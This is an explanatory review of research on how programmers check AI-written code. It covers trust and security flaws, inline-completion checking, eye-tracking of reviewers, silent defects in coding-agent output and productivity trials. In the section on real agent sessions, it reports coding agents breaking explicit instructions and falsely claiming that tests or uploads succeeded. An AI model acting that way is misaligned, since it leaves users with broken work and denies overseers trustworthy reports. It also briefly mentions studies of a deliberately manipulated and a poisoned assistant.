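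An assistant could raise programmers' confidence simply because its code arrives complete and runs. One participant in the Stanford study wasn't sure what properties an encryption key needed, planned to test the code later and added, "I'll trust my AI for now". Testing whether encrypted text can be decrypted won't reveal a weak cipher, so a person who plans to test the code instead of reading it may never find the flaw.

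### Distrust, edits and safer code

Participants who trusted the assistant less wrote safer code. In the `/safedir` task, assistant users who wrote secure solutions rated their trust in it at 1.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those who wrote insecure ones. In the signing task the ratings were 1.0 and 3.5, but only one assistant user solved that task securely, so the 1.0 is one person's rating.

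People with security experience also copied less of the model's output on some tasks. They copied 9% of its answers on the encryption task, compared with 22% for the others, and 7% on the database task, compared with 25%. On the signing and file tasks there was almost no difference. Of the assisted group's secure solutions, 87% differed considerably from the closest answer the model had given.

Assisted participants made an average of 4.6 requests per task. Those who described the task, supplied the first line of the function or asked for small helper functions tended to get safer code. About 60% reused the model's earlier output in a new request. This was less common among requests that led to secure answers, probably because reuse carries any flaw in the earlier output into the next version. Participants could also change the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how varied its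 answers are. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone.

Perry and colleagues suggest that the temperature setting might itself affect security. A simpler explanation is that people who adjust settings and rewrite requests are more skilled or more careful, and would have written safer code anyway. Skill could also explain the link between distrust and safer code, because someone who knows that a cipher is weak has good reason to distrust a model that recommends it. Telling inexperienced programmers to trust the model less won't give them that knowledge.

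*Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* gives a similar picture of what knowledge changes.

In a 2026 study, nearly nine in ten participants asked ChatGPT to write a specific protection, whether they had more or less security expertise. Those with more expertise more often asked it to refine its code, explain the protections, suggest alternatives and check whether the code was secure.

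Few participants asked for secure code. In the Stanford study, 1% of requests mentioned security, and only two of the 44 professionals studied by Mousavi and colleagues explicitly considered it in their requests. The researchers later tried requests that named the security problem, but these fixed only some of the misuses. Writing such a request also takes much of the knowledge a reviewer would need to find the flaw.

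The logs kept by Sandoval and colleagues come closest to showing how people review suggestions. In the assisted group, people had typed about 60% of the code and 63% of the flaws themselves, so the model's code was about as flawed as theirs. The researchers followed one flaw, in which the program keeps using memory after releasing it. Of the 24 people whose final programs had this flaw, 17 saw it in a suggestion before it appeared in their code. The assistant suggested the flaw to one of them 69 times. That person accepted it five times, and the final program had it in four places. People pass over suggestions for many reasons, such as wanting to type something else, so the other 64 are not necessarily cases of successful review.

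### An assistant that recommends the wrong method

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to write code that stores passwords and divided them into four conditions. Three of these used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to recommend MD5, the weak method used in the registration code. The researchers also tested security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions and published guidelines on password storage.

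Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) report in *Helpful or Harmful?* that neither the warnings nor the prompts overcame the developers' reliance on the assistant. In the registration experiment, by contrast, asking reviewers to look for security issues made them far more likely to notice MD5. Those reviewers were looking for faults in somebody else's code, whereas the freelancers needed a working solution and would have had to replace the assistant's if they rejected it. That difference may explain the results, though the experiments also differed in their participants and the wording of their instructions.

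Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, watched 21 people store passwords with the help of AI assistants. The participants tended to put convenience before security, but explicit instructions to write secure code steered them towards secure solutions. The assistant may explain why these instructions worked when the warnings failed. An ordinary assistant will often suggest a better method if the person passes the instruction on, but a person whose assistant has been set up by researchers to recommend MD5 must find a better method alone. If so, telling programmers to think about security works partly because it changes what they ask for, and it helps less when the model's advice is wrong. The manipulated assistant is not evidence of how often models give wrong advice, because the researchers chose what it recommended.

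Attackers can also tamper with an assistant. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) found that professional developers who used a tampered assistant wrote more insecure code.

### Repairing vulnerabilities, and the lack of newer results

In all these experiments people wrote new code. Biolo and colleagues designed one in which participants repair vulnerable code, and published the plan in June 2026 with the results of a small pilot. Participants get flawed Python code from real open-source projects and tests they can run as often as they like, but they aren't told what the vulnerability is or where it lies. After participants submit a repair, the researchers run hidden tests that attack the program in other ways. A "fake fix" is a repair that passes the visible tests of the program's ordinary functions but fails a security test. The researchers expect people with a model to work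 faster but produce more fake fixes.

In the pilot, eight doctoral students each made two repairs by hand and two with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They had 20 minutes per repair.

| | By hand (16 repairs) | With the model (16 repairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked and passed all security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

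The result ran against the hypothesis, but two fake fixes are far too few to refute it. If they had fallen at random among the 32 repairs, both would have been manual about a quarter of the time. The participants also said that they understood little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved and trusted the model's output without much checking. Their trust did no apparent harm here, but it could if the model made a mistake that the visible tests didn't catch.

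For the main experiment, Biolo and colleagues plan to recruit 60 freelancers, give them 30 minutes per repair and let them choose among gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They had not reported results when they published the plan.

Very few controlled experiments have compared programmers who use a model from 2025 or 2026 with programmers who work without one. The Stanford, C and Java experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier, and even the planned repair experiment uses small, free models. Newer models may choose safe libraries more often, which would remove many of the flaws in the Stanford results. They also write longer and more convincing code, which gives a programmer more to check and perhaps less reason to suspect a mistake. New experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger.

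## How programmers check inline completions as they work

The experiments on writing code with an assistant mostly judged what people handed in, so they show which mistakes got through but seldom how. Other studies recorded what programmers did in the seconds after a suggestion appeared. Most of them recorded people using GitHub Copilot around 2022, when it mainly offered code as grey text at the cursor. Models write better code now, and programmers also get code from chat windows and coding agents, so the studies' numbers are partly out of date. But editors still offer grey text, and programmers still have a few seconds to decide what to do with it.

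### The moment a suggestion appears

In August 2022, Copilot sent some of the surrounding code to a language model when the programmer paused, and displayed the model's continuation in grey. The programmer could press Tab to accept it, press Escape or keep typing to reject it, or look at up to two alternatives.

In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues recorded 21 programmers using Copilot, each for about 12 minutes on a small task, usually in Python. Right afterwards, each programmer watched a video of the session and labelled each part with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or checking a suggestion. The programmers saw 1,024 suggestions, about one every 15 seconds, and accepted 34%. On average they spent 22% of the session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code.

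The labels depend on people's memory of what they were thinking a few minutes earlier. The study also had no group without Copilot, so the 22% doesn't show whether checking suggestions takes longer than checking one's own code.

Here is a suggestion of the kind that a programmer has to judge in those few seconds, written as an illustration. The programmer has a list of scores in which −1 marks a missing score. They type the comment, and the assistant proposes the rest:

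```python
# replace each missing score (-1) with the average of the others
def fill_missing(scores):
    average = sum(scores) / len(scores)
    return [average if s == -1 else s for s in scores]
```

The function adds up the scores, divides by how many there are, and replaces each −1 in the list with that average. The bug is that the sum and the count include the missing scores. For the list 4, −1, 6, the function calculates 9/3 = 3, but the average of the real scores is 5.

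### Checking at a glance

Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from academia, talk through their work on tasks such as building part of a chat program. They describe two ways of using Copilot. In "acceleration", programmers know what they want to write and use Copilot to type it faster. In "exploration", they don't know how to proceed and use Copilot to find an approach. Programmers often switched between the two within a task.

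People who were accelerating checked suggestions by looking for features they expected, such as a function name or a loop. One participant immediately rejected a suggestion that used a loop because they wanted a recursive function. Another dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. A third accepted a call to `handshake()`, checked whether that function existed, and changed the name to the real one, `do_dh_handshake()`. These checks were so quick that they didn't seem to interrupt the work.

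Programmers who glance at a completion notice code that has the wrong shape, but they often miss a wrong value in code that looks right. Someone who expects `fill_missing` to contain a sum, a division and a check for −1 will find all three even if the code uses a wrong value. Programmers who have already worked out the line in their head can check the completion more closely against it, but this doesn't help if they would have made the same mistake.

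Programmers can also catch their own mistakes through the comparison. One participant saw a suggestion that checked whether two users of the chat program were different people, and said they probably wouldn't have remembered to add that check.

### Accepting first and checking later

Programmers also accept code that they haven't properly checked. Mozannar and colleagues' participants labelled 61 stretches of their sessions as "deferring thought". Some wanted to see the code in the editor's usual colours, which make it easier to read than grey text. Others had to wait because Copilot was proposing code line by line. In one session it suggested a line that used a function, `cost`, that didn't exist yet. The programmer couldn't judge the line until Copilot had also suggested `cost`, which used another function that nobody had written.

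Length doesn't explain why people put off checking some suggestions, since those averaged 76 characters and the others 69. The two groups had quite different outcomes afterwards.

| | Checked before accepting | Accepted, check put off |
|---|---|---|
| Checked right after accepting | 19% | 53% |
| Average checking time, up to acceptance only | 4.0 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Average checking time, including checks after acceptance | 7.0 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
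| Edited after accepting | 18% | 53% |

Measuring only the time between a suggestion and the Tab key would miss most of the checking. It would also overrate the suggestions, because programmers accept some code just to get a better look at it. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how much of the accepted code remains after, for example, ten minutes. That is a better measure of whether programmers found the code useful, but it also counts code with bugs that nobody noticed.

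Not all of the edits fixed bugs that people caught. Some programmers accept code that they already intend to change, like the participant in Barke and colleagues' study who took a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify. When people put off a check, they went on to something else first in 47% of cases, and some of that code may never have been checked.

In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) gave 24 people, nearly all students, one Python task with Copilot and another with an ordinary autocomplete tool that suggests a single word at a time. They noted eight cases in which participants relied on Copilot too much. One participant accepted code without being sure what it did and said, "I'll figure it out later". Some people who put off checking later spent a long time tracking down errors.

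### Reading, running and looking things up

Programmers checked more carefully when they were exploring. Barke and colleagues saw them read suggestions line by line, run the code, look up functions in the documentation and rely on type checkers. These tools find certain mistakes without running the program, such as text used where the code needs a number. One participant, writing in Rust, finished a task without running the program once because they trusted the type checker to find problems. A type checker would not catch the wrong average in `fill_missing`, because the right one is also a number.

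Programmers spent a larger share of their checking time running the code during acceleration than during exploration. Barke and colleagues say this is because code is often incomplete during exploration and can't run, and because people spend so long reading it that other checks take up a smaller share.

Some participants opened a panel with up to ten suggestions and trusted a function more if it appeared in several of them. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the suggestions come from the same model, and a mistake the model often makes will also appear several times. People also tended to study the first suggestion closely and skim the others. Web searches have an advantage because, as a participant in Vaithilingam and colleagues' study pointed out, other people on a programming forum compare answers and post better ones.

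The most direct check for a functional bug is to compare the code with the request. A participant in Mozannar and colleagues' study asked for the position of the largest number in a table and got code that found the number itself. The participant noticed, reworded the request and accepted the next suggestion.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, tracked the eye movements of 28 people from a university as they checked and repaired three small Java programs, parts of which Copilot had written. The researchers had chosen requests that led Copilot to make typical mistakes and left the requests in the code as comments. Participants often looked back and forth between the comments and the code, probably to find where the two disagreed. On average, they ran the program to see its output 7.5 times per task and used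 the debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its values, 2.4 times.

### Values beside the code

To find out what a line does, a programmer usually has to add a command that prints a value, run the program and find the value in the output. Barke and colleagues recommend making this easier with live programming, in which the editor runs the code continuously and displays the values next to it. They did not test the idea. With the scores 4, −1 and 6, an editor of this kind might show:

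| Line in `fill_missing` | Value shown |
|---|---|
| `average = sum(scores) / len(scores)` | 3.0 |
| `return [average if s == -1 else s for s in scores]` | [4, 3.0, 6] |

An average of 3 can't be right, because both real scores are higher. Programmers can see this without understanding the code or deciding to test it, which should help most with suggestions they would otherwise only glance at.

Whether the display reveals the bug depends on the example, though. With the scores 4 and 6 and none missing, it shows the correct average of 5. With 990 real scores that average 50 and ten missing ones, it shows 49.49, which few people would question. Live values make it easier to run the code, but the programmer still has to pick an input that exposes the bug and know roughly what the answer should be. They would be little help with a vulnerability like those in the `/safedir` function, because the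 programmer would have to think of the attacker's input first.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people check more when the result is easy to see. Barke and colleagues' participants spent more time running code on a task that drew a chart than on a puzzle that came with a ready-made test. The researchers suggest that a chart is easy and exciting to inspect, but the difference could also be chance because so few people did each task.

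### Repairing the code or starting again

A programmer who sees that a suggestion is wrong may still struggle to fix it. In the experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues, participants failed to finish 5 of 24 tasks with Copilot and 2 of 24 with ordinary autocomplete. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the recordings show that three of the five Copilot failures began with a wrong suggestion that the participant tried to repair. One participant had to collect the links from a web page, and Copilot suggested a regular expression, a pattern that describes which text to look for. Regular expressions are very hard to get right for web pages, and Python has libraries that do the job better. The participant recognised that the code was wrong but kept trying to fix the pattern until the 20-minute limit.

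In a study with 24 participants, twelve tried to repair faulty suggestions, and all of them found it difficult. Seven said they would rather delete the code and write their own. Starting over wastes less time than it seems to, because programmers who rewrite a function know what each line is for. In Barke and colleagues' study, Copilot opened a file as read-only, so one participant's program failed whenever it tried to write to the file. The participant never found the cause and spent a long time adding code for an unrelated problem.

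Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect from a person. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, Copilot had to write a program that finds a path through a grid of numbers, but it hard-coded the answers from the example instead of calculating the path. Several participants wondered whether the numbers had a special meaning. They couldn't ask Copilot why it had written the code that way, as they could have asked a colleague. Programmers can now ask a chat assistant such questions, although its answers may be wrong too.

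Unfamiliar mistakes can also be easier to see. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study said they fall into the same traps again when debugging their own code, whereas Copilot approaches a problem from a different angle.

### What eye movements can show

People often say that programmers check a model's code less carefully than a person's. This could mean that they spend less time on it, pay it less attention or catch fewer of its bugs. Researchers have used eye trackers to measure time and attention directly.

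An eye tracker sits below the screen and records many times a second where a person is looking. When people read, their eyes stop at a point, take in the text around it and jump to the next point. The stops are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades. Researchers usually count a stop as a fixation if it lasts at least 200 milliseconds. Adding up the durations of the fixations on a piece of code gives the time a person spent taking it in. Short saccades suggest that the person read word by word, and long ones suggest that they skimmed or skipped.

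Neither measure shows what the person was thinking. A reviewer who looks for three seconds at the line that calculates the average in `fill_missing` may be working out which scores it includes, or may have forgotten what `len` does. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers who fixated longer on buggy code also found more bugs. This doesn't prove that looking longer helps, since people also look longer at a bug once they have found it.

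### Labelling code as model-written

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in four files containing only code that people had written before Copilot's public release, but told reviewers that a model had written some of it. The 32 reviewers were professionals from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the software industry. In the study's scenario, they worked for a company that let programmers use a chatbot called CodeForgeAI, which the researchers had invented, as long as they labelled its code. Each person reviewed four files, two of which contained labelled segments. The label was a highlighted comment with the chatbot's name, the date and time, and the request that had supposedly produced the code.

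The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a segment with a label and others saw the same segment without one. Any consistent difference in how people read it should therefore come from the label, not the code.

Participants fixated longer on the labelled code. They spent about 15 seconds on a six-line segment without the label and about 20 with it. On a 25-line segment, the label added 15 seconds (60%). It made almost no difference for very short or simple segments. People varied a lot, so the figures for single segments are imprecise, but the overall effect on fixation time was clearly above zero.

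The length of the saccades barely changed, averaging between 85 and 110 pixels, or roughly four or five words, with or without the label. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only reviewed it for longer.

That conclusion depends on saccade length being a good measure of thoroughness, but saccade length doesn't capture rereading, which is one of the main things a careful reviewer does. Someone who reads a segment twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length both times, so the average length doesn't change but the fixation time doubles. The results could mean that people reread some labelled code, or that they stared at it without learning more.

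The label also included the request, which the unlabelled code lacked. Fourteen participants used the request. Some compared it with the code, looking back and forth as in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, and others read it first to learn what the code was for. Part of the extra time may therefore come from the request and not from suspicion of the model. An experiment with a label that only named the chatbot could separate the two effects.

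Twenty participants said they judged all the code by the same standards, though even they tended to glance at the labelled parts. Among the other twelve, those who trusted models more expected labelled code to have sound logic but poor style, and concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the file. Those who trusted models less looked for logical errors. A reviewer who trusts models may therefore spend extra time on labelled code and still be less likely to find a bug like the one in `fill_missing`. Participants' employers typically told them to be careful with model-written code but didn't explain how.

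### Attention that moves to the tests

Reviewers may also look at different things when they think a machine wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which people reviewed patches (small changes that repair a bug). Automatic repair tools had produced all the patches, but the researchers presented some as written by people. Reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a patch came from a machine. The length of their saccades (quick eye movements) was about the same either way, as in Khojah and colleagues' experiment.

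Looking at the tests is sensible if they are good, but risky if they cover only the easy cases. For example, a test of `fill_missing` on a list without missing scores would pass. Khojah and colleagues couldn't have found a shift of attention to the tests, because they gave their reviewers only the code and the label. This may be one reason why the reviewers spent the extra time on the labelled code itself.

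In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review six Java patches labelled as high or low priority and as written by a senior or junior developer. The priority label affected how long the students took, and both labels affected where they looked, but neither affected whether they accepted a patch. The paper needs some caution because part of its method section describes a different study, which compared Copilot with a human partner. If the result is right, longer reading times don't guarantee better decisions.

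### Bugs caught

Khojah and colleagues deliberately didn't count how many of the planted faults people found, so their experiment can't show whether the extra time helped. Tang and colleagues counted how many of 12 bugs each participant fixed, and told only 14 of their 28 participants that Copilot had written the code. Those who were told fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others (p = 0.04), a difference of about one and a half bugs per person. They did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

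In the one experiment here that measured bugs, people did better when they knew that a model had written the code. This counts against the claim that programmers are careless with model-written code, at least when they are told where it came from and asked to look for mistakes. Those who knew also reported a heavier mental workload, which suggests that they were trying harder.

All participants could use Copilot for the repairs, but those who knew that it had written the code used it more, so some of their gain in bugs fixed could come from the tool and not from closer reading. Tang and colleagues counted the bugs that people fixed, so a person who spotted a bug but couldn't repair it in time scored the same as one who missed it. Most participants were students, including 12 who had only just finished an introductory Java course.

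In the experiment, 11 of the 14 people who weren't told that Copilot had written the code said afterwards that they hadn't realised a model wrote it, even though the session had begun with a lesson on how to use Copilot. Once a programmer accepts an inline completion, it looks like any other code in the file. A colleague who reviews it later usually can't tell which lines came from a model, and so can't take extra care with them unless the author says which they are.

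Labelling the code would take little effort, and the experiments give some reason to expect that reviewers would spend more time on labelled code. It is harder to predict whether this would last. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, only a few segments had labels, so they stood out. In a project where a model wrote most of the code, most of it would have a label, and reviewers couldn't spend 60% longer on everything.

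A programmer who accepts a completion doesn't need a label but, unlike these reviewers, hasn't been asked to look for mistakes. They want to finish the function, and another suggestion may arrive in 15 seconds. Better models make checking harder in one respect, because a person who has accepted twenty good suggestions in a row has less reason to read the next one closely.

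## Experiments and logs of people supervising coding agents

With inline completion, a programmer sees each suggestion before it enters the program. When a programmer gives a coding agent a task, the agent edits the files, runs commands and tests, fixes some of its own errors and reports what it did. The programmer may not look at the code until the whole change is ready, and then has to judge many lines at once without having made the decisions behind them.

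According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026), two Harvard researchers found that developers produced 30% more lines of code with AI, but reviewing and merging a pull request took 49% longer.

Programmers can also stop following an agent's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Another asked an agent to build something, checked a few functions and moved on without reading the code. A third paid little attention to what the agent did "unless it is not working", which makes sense only if faults are visible.

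An agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence that its code works. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, had four models attempt 50 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, five times each. OpenAI's GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of its patches passed the project's tests. In further runs, Mehta fixed the bug beforehand and still gave the models the bug report. The models should have changed nothing, but each edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of these runs.

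A good set of tests could have caught those failures. A silent defect is harder to catch because it raises no error and the code passes the programmer's checks.

### An agent with planned mistakes

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people, aged 19 to 35, who knew at least basic Python. Six rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced. In each of six tasks, they asked a coding agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into the file.

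The researchers controlled whether the agent's first version was correct, had a silent defect or had a blatant one. Blatant defects failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the task description. They couldn't see the checks, but their code had to pass them before they could submit it. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, so participants knew that passing didn't prove the code correct.

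The six tasks formed two rounds of three, with one function of each kind in each round. Participants saw their results after the first round. One person didn't work on their last silent defect, and participants fixed 28 of the remaining 71 instances (39%).

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in a room | also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | drops people who attended more than one | 3 of 12 |
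| Find each machine's current status | keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | keeps a member's first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | lets duplicates with different capitals back in | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The hardest defect was a single wrong operator, `<=` instead of `<`, the kind of error that mutation tools insert. Some of the 11 people who didn't fix it may never have read the line.

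### The refund example

In the charges task, the function has to add up what each member owes. Approved charges count, cancelled charges don't, and refunds reduce the total. Here is a simple version with the same defect, written as an illustration:

```python
def member_totals(charges):
    totals = {}
    for member, amount, status in charges:
        if status == "approved":
            totals[member] = totals.get(member, 0) + amount
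    return totals
```

The function adds each approved charge to that member's total and skips everything else, so it treats a refund like a cancellation.

| Charges for one member | Right total | Function's total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 approved | 50 | 50 |
| 50 approved, 30 cancelled | 50 | 50 |
| 50 approved, 50 refunded | 0 | 50 |

The repair is to subtract refunds:

```python
        elif status == "refunded":
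            totals[member] = totals.get(member, 0) - amount
```

If the example in the task description has no refund, rerunning it won't reveal the defect, because the function gives the correct answer every time. A programmer who thinks about the requirements and tries a cancelled charge also gets a correct answer. A test exposes the defect only if its input includes a refund, but someone who reads the code with the requirements in mind can see that it never subtracts anything.

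Asking the agent to check its work may not help either. It may run the same example, or compare the code with its own misreading of the task. If it writes a test for refunds, the test may expect the wrong total. Mehta's results suggest that such misreadings persist. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of GPT-5's patches failed, and they resembled one another much more than patches for unrelated bugs did, although some resemblance is natural because patches for the same bug tend to change the same code. An agent might well find the defect if the programmer asked how the code handles refunds, but thinking to ask about refunds is the hard part.

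### Where people lost track of the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues used prompts, test runs, edits and video to trace how far each participant got with each silent defect.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 instances) | Round 2 (35 instances) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
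| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it without passing through these stages | 1 | 1 |

In most of the 43 failures, people never produced evidence of the defect. In 6 cases they relied on the required checks alone, in 23 they did only general checking, such as running the supplied example again, and in 5 they tested a plausible but unrelated risk. In another 5, they produced evidence of the defect, such as a wrong output, but didn't realise what it meant. In the last 4, they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

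The amount of checking is therefore a poor indicator of its quality. More than nine in ten participants did some extra checking in both rounds, yet the number of fixes rose from 10 to 18. About half of that gain came from more people checking a relevant risk. The other half came from fewer people making mistakes after that check. In particular, one person misread the evidence in the second round, compared with four in the first.

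The second round probably overstates how well people would do in ordinary work. Participants had just seen their results, and one said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of feedback because everyone saw their results. Even the first-round figure of 28% comes from people who knew that the checks were incomplete. But one participant said they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher.

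Visible failures may also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Confidence, time and skill

Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

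People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that extra time must have gone to repairing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking would have caught more.

Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that people don't learn to catch an agent's mistakes simply by using agents a lot.

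The functions were short and the researchers chose the defects, so the 39% is not an estimate for agents in real projects. The paper also gives no false alarm rate for the correct functions.

### Complaints in real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong when people use coding agents in their own work. It uses logs that developers had made public, covering 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, picked out episodes in which a user corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, then discarded those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

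The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misunderstood what the user wanted in 27% and wrote faulty code in 18%. In 23% it misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a test or an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. (An episode can fall into several groups.) Users can easily catch a false claim about something visible, such as whether a new button on a web page works, but a claim that a function handles refunds correctly is harder to check.

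The logs leave out every fault that the user didn't complain about. Some users never notice a fault, and others discard the code or repair it by hand without telling the agent. The study therefore can't show what share of agents' faults people catch.

The same gap affects other results. In 90.5% of the episodes, the only visible harm was wasted effort or lost trust, but this figure would miss vulnerabilities that nobody noticed. Of the 1,504 episodes that the user and agent visibly resolved, 91% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the user objected, and only 3% with the agent correcting itself. Tang and colleagues treat this as a sign that safety depends on developers' oversight. That may be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it. An episode entered the data only if the user objected, so mistakes that agents fixed on their own would mostly be missing.

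The trends over time are just as hard to interpret. Episodes per user message fell, as did the share involving faulty code, while the share involving misreporting grew. Better agents would produce this pattern, but so would users who read less of the code. Faulty code made up 23% of episodes in code editors and 8% in command-line sessions, where people tend to hand over larger tasks. Command-line agents may write better code, or their users may see less of it. Tang and colleagues also warn that the two groups used different agents for different work.

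### The time it takes to check

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial that shows how much time careful developers spent on a model's output in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks from those projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

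Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. As in the silent-defect experiment, people misjudged the results of their own work.

The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. On 44 tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, equal to more than half of the 19 extra minutes. The comparison is rough, because developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting, and saved some on writing code and looking things up. The 9% probably understates the time spent checking, since the researchers counted testing and debugging separately.

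These developers were strict reviewers, accepting fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting all of the resulting code. Other developers on the projects typically reviewed the finished work, and revisions after that review took about as long with AI as without it. This suggests that the quality was similar, but nobody counted the bugs that remained after review.

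METR no longer treats the 19% slowdown from its first experiment as a guide to current tools. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. The estimates are probably too low, because some developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks from the experiment that they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

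METR's later work doesn't settle the question. The median respondent in its survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026) reported working three times as fast with AI, but METR warns that developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it only compares the two models.

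These later estimates concern overall speed, so the 9% share for reviewing and cleaning up dates from early 2025 and may well have changed since. Some developers in the second experiment ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long any one task took.

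## What project records and surveys show about review in practice

Experiments show how people review a few code samples chosen by researchers. Code-hosting sites such as GitHub keep each pull request with its comments, revisions and approval. These records of ordinary review cover far more changes than any experiment and come from people doing their real work, but researchers can't use them to measure a reviewer's recall.

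### What reviewers ask for

Most of the problems that reviewers find do not affect what the program does. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified the findings of nine reviews in companies and 23 by students. About 75% concerned how easily other programmers could understand and change the code. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) found a similar ratio in more than 1,400 changes that programmers had made to code under review in two projects.

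*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) gives a lower figure for Microsoft, where about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. The figure is probably lower because it counts all comments, including questions and remarks that lead to no change.

All these figures describe human-written code, and none measures recall, the share of existing bugs that reviewers find. If a reviewer asks for three clearer names and reports one bug, 25% of the comments concern functional problems, whether the code had one bug or ten.

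The balance may be different for agents' code. Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 line comments on 3,177 agent pull requests into 12 themes (*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026). Functional correctness was the most common theme, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). This may partly reflect who writes the comments. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 2026).

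Reviewers may also overlook problems that don't stop the code from working. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' changes contained significantly more redundant code, which repeats something the project already has, than people's changes did. Yet reviewers' comments on the agents' changes were more neutral or positive in tone. The researchers conclude that reviewers check whether code works but not whether it duplicates other code. Tone is weak evidence for that, since people may be less inclined to get angry with a machine.

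### Vulnerabilities that passed review in Chromium OS

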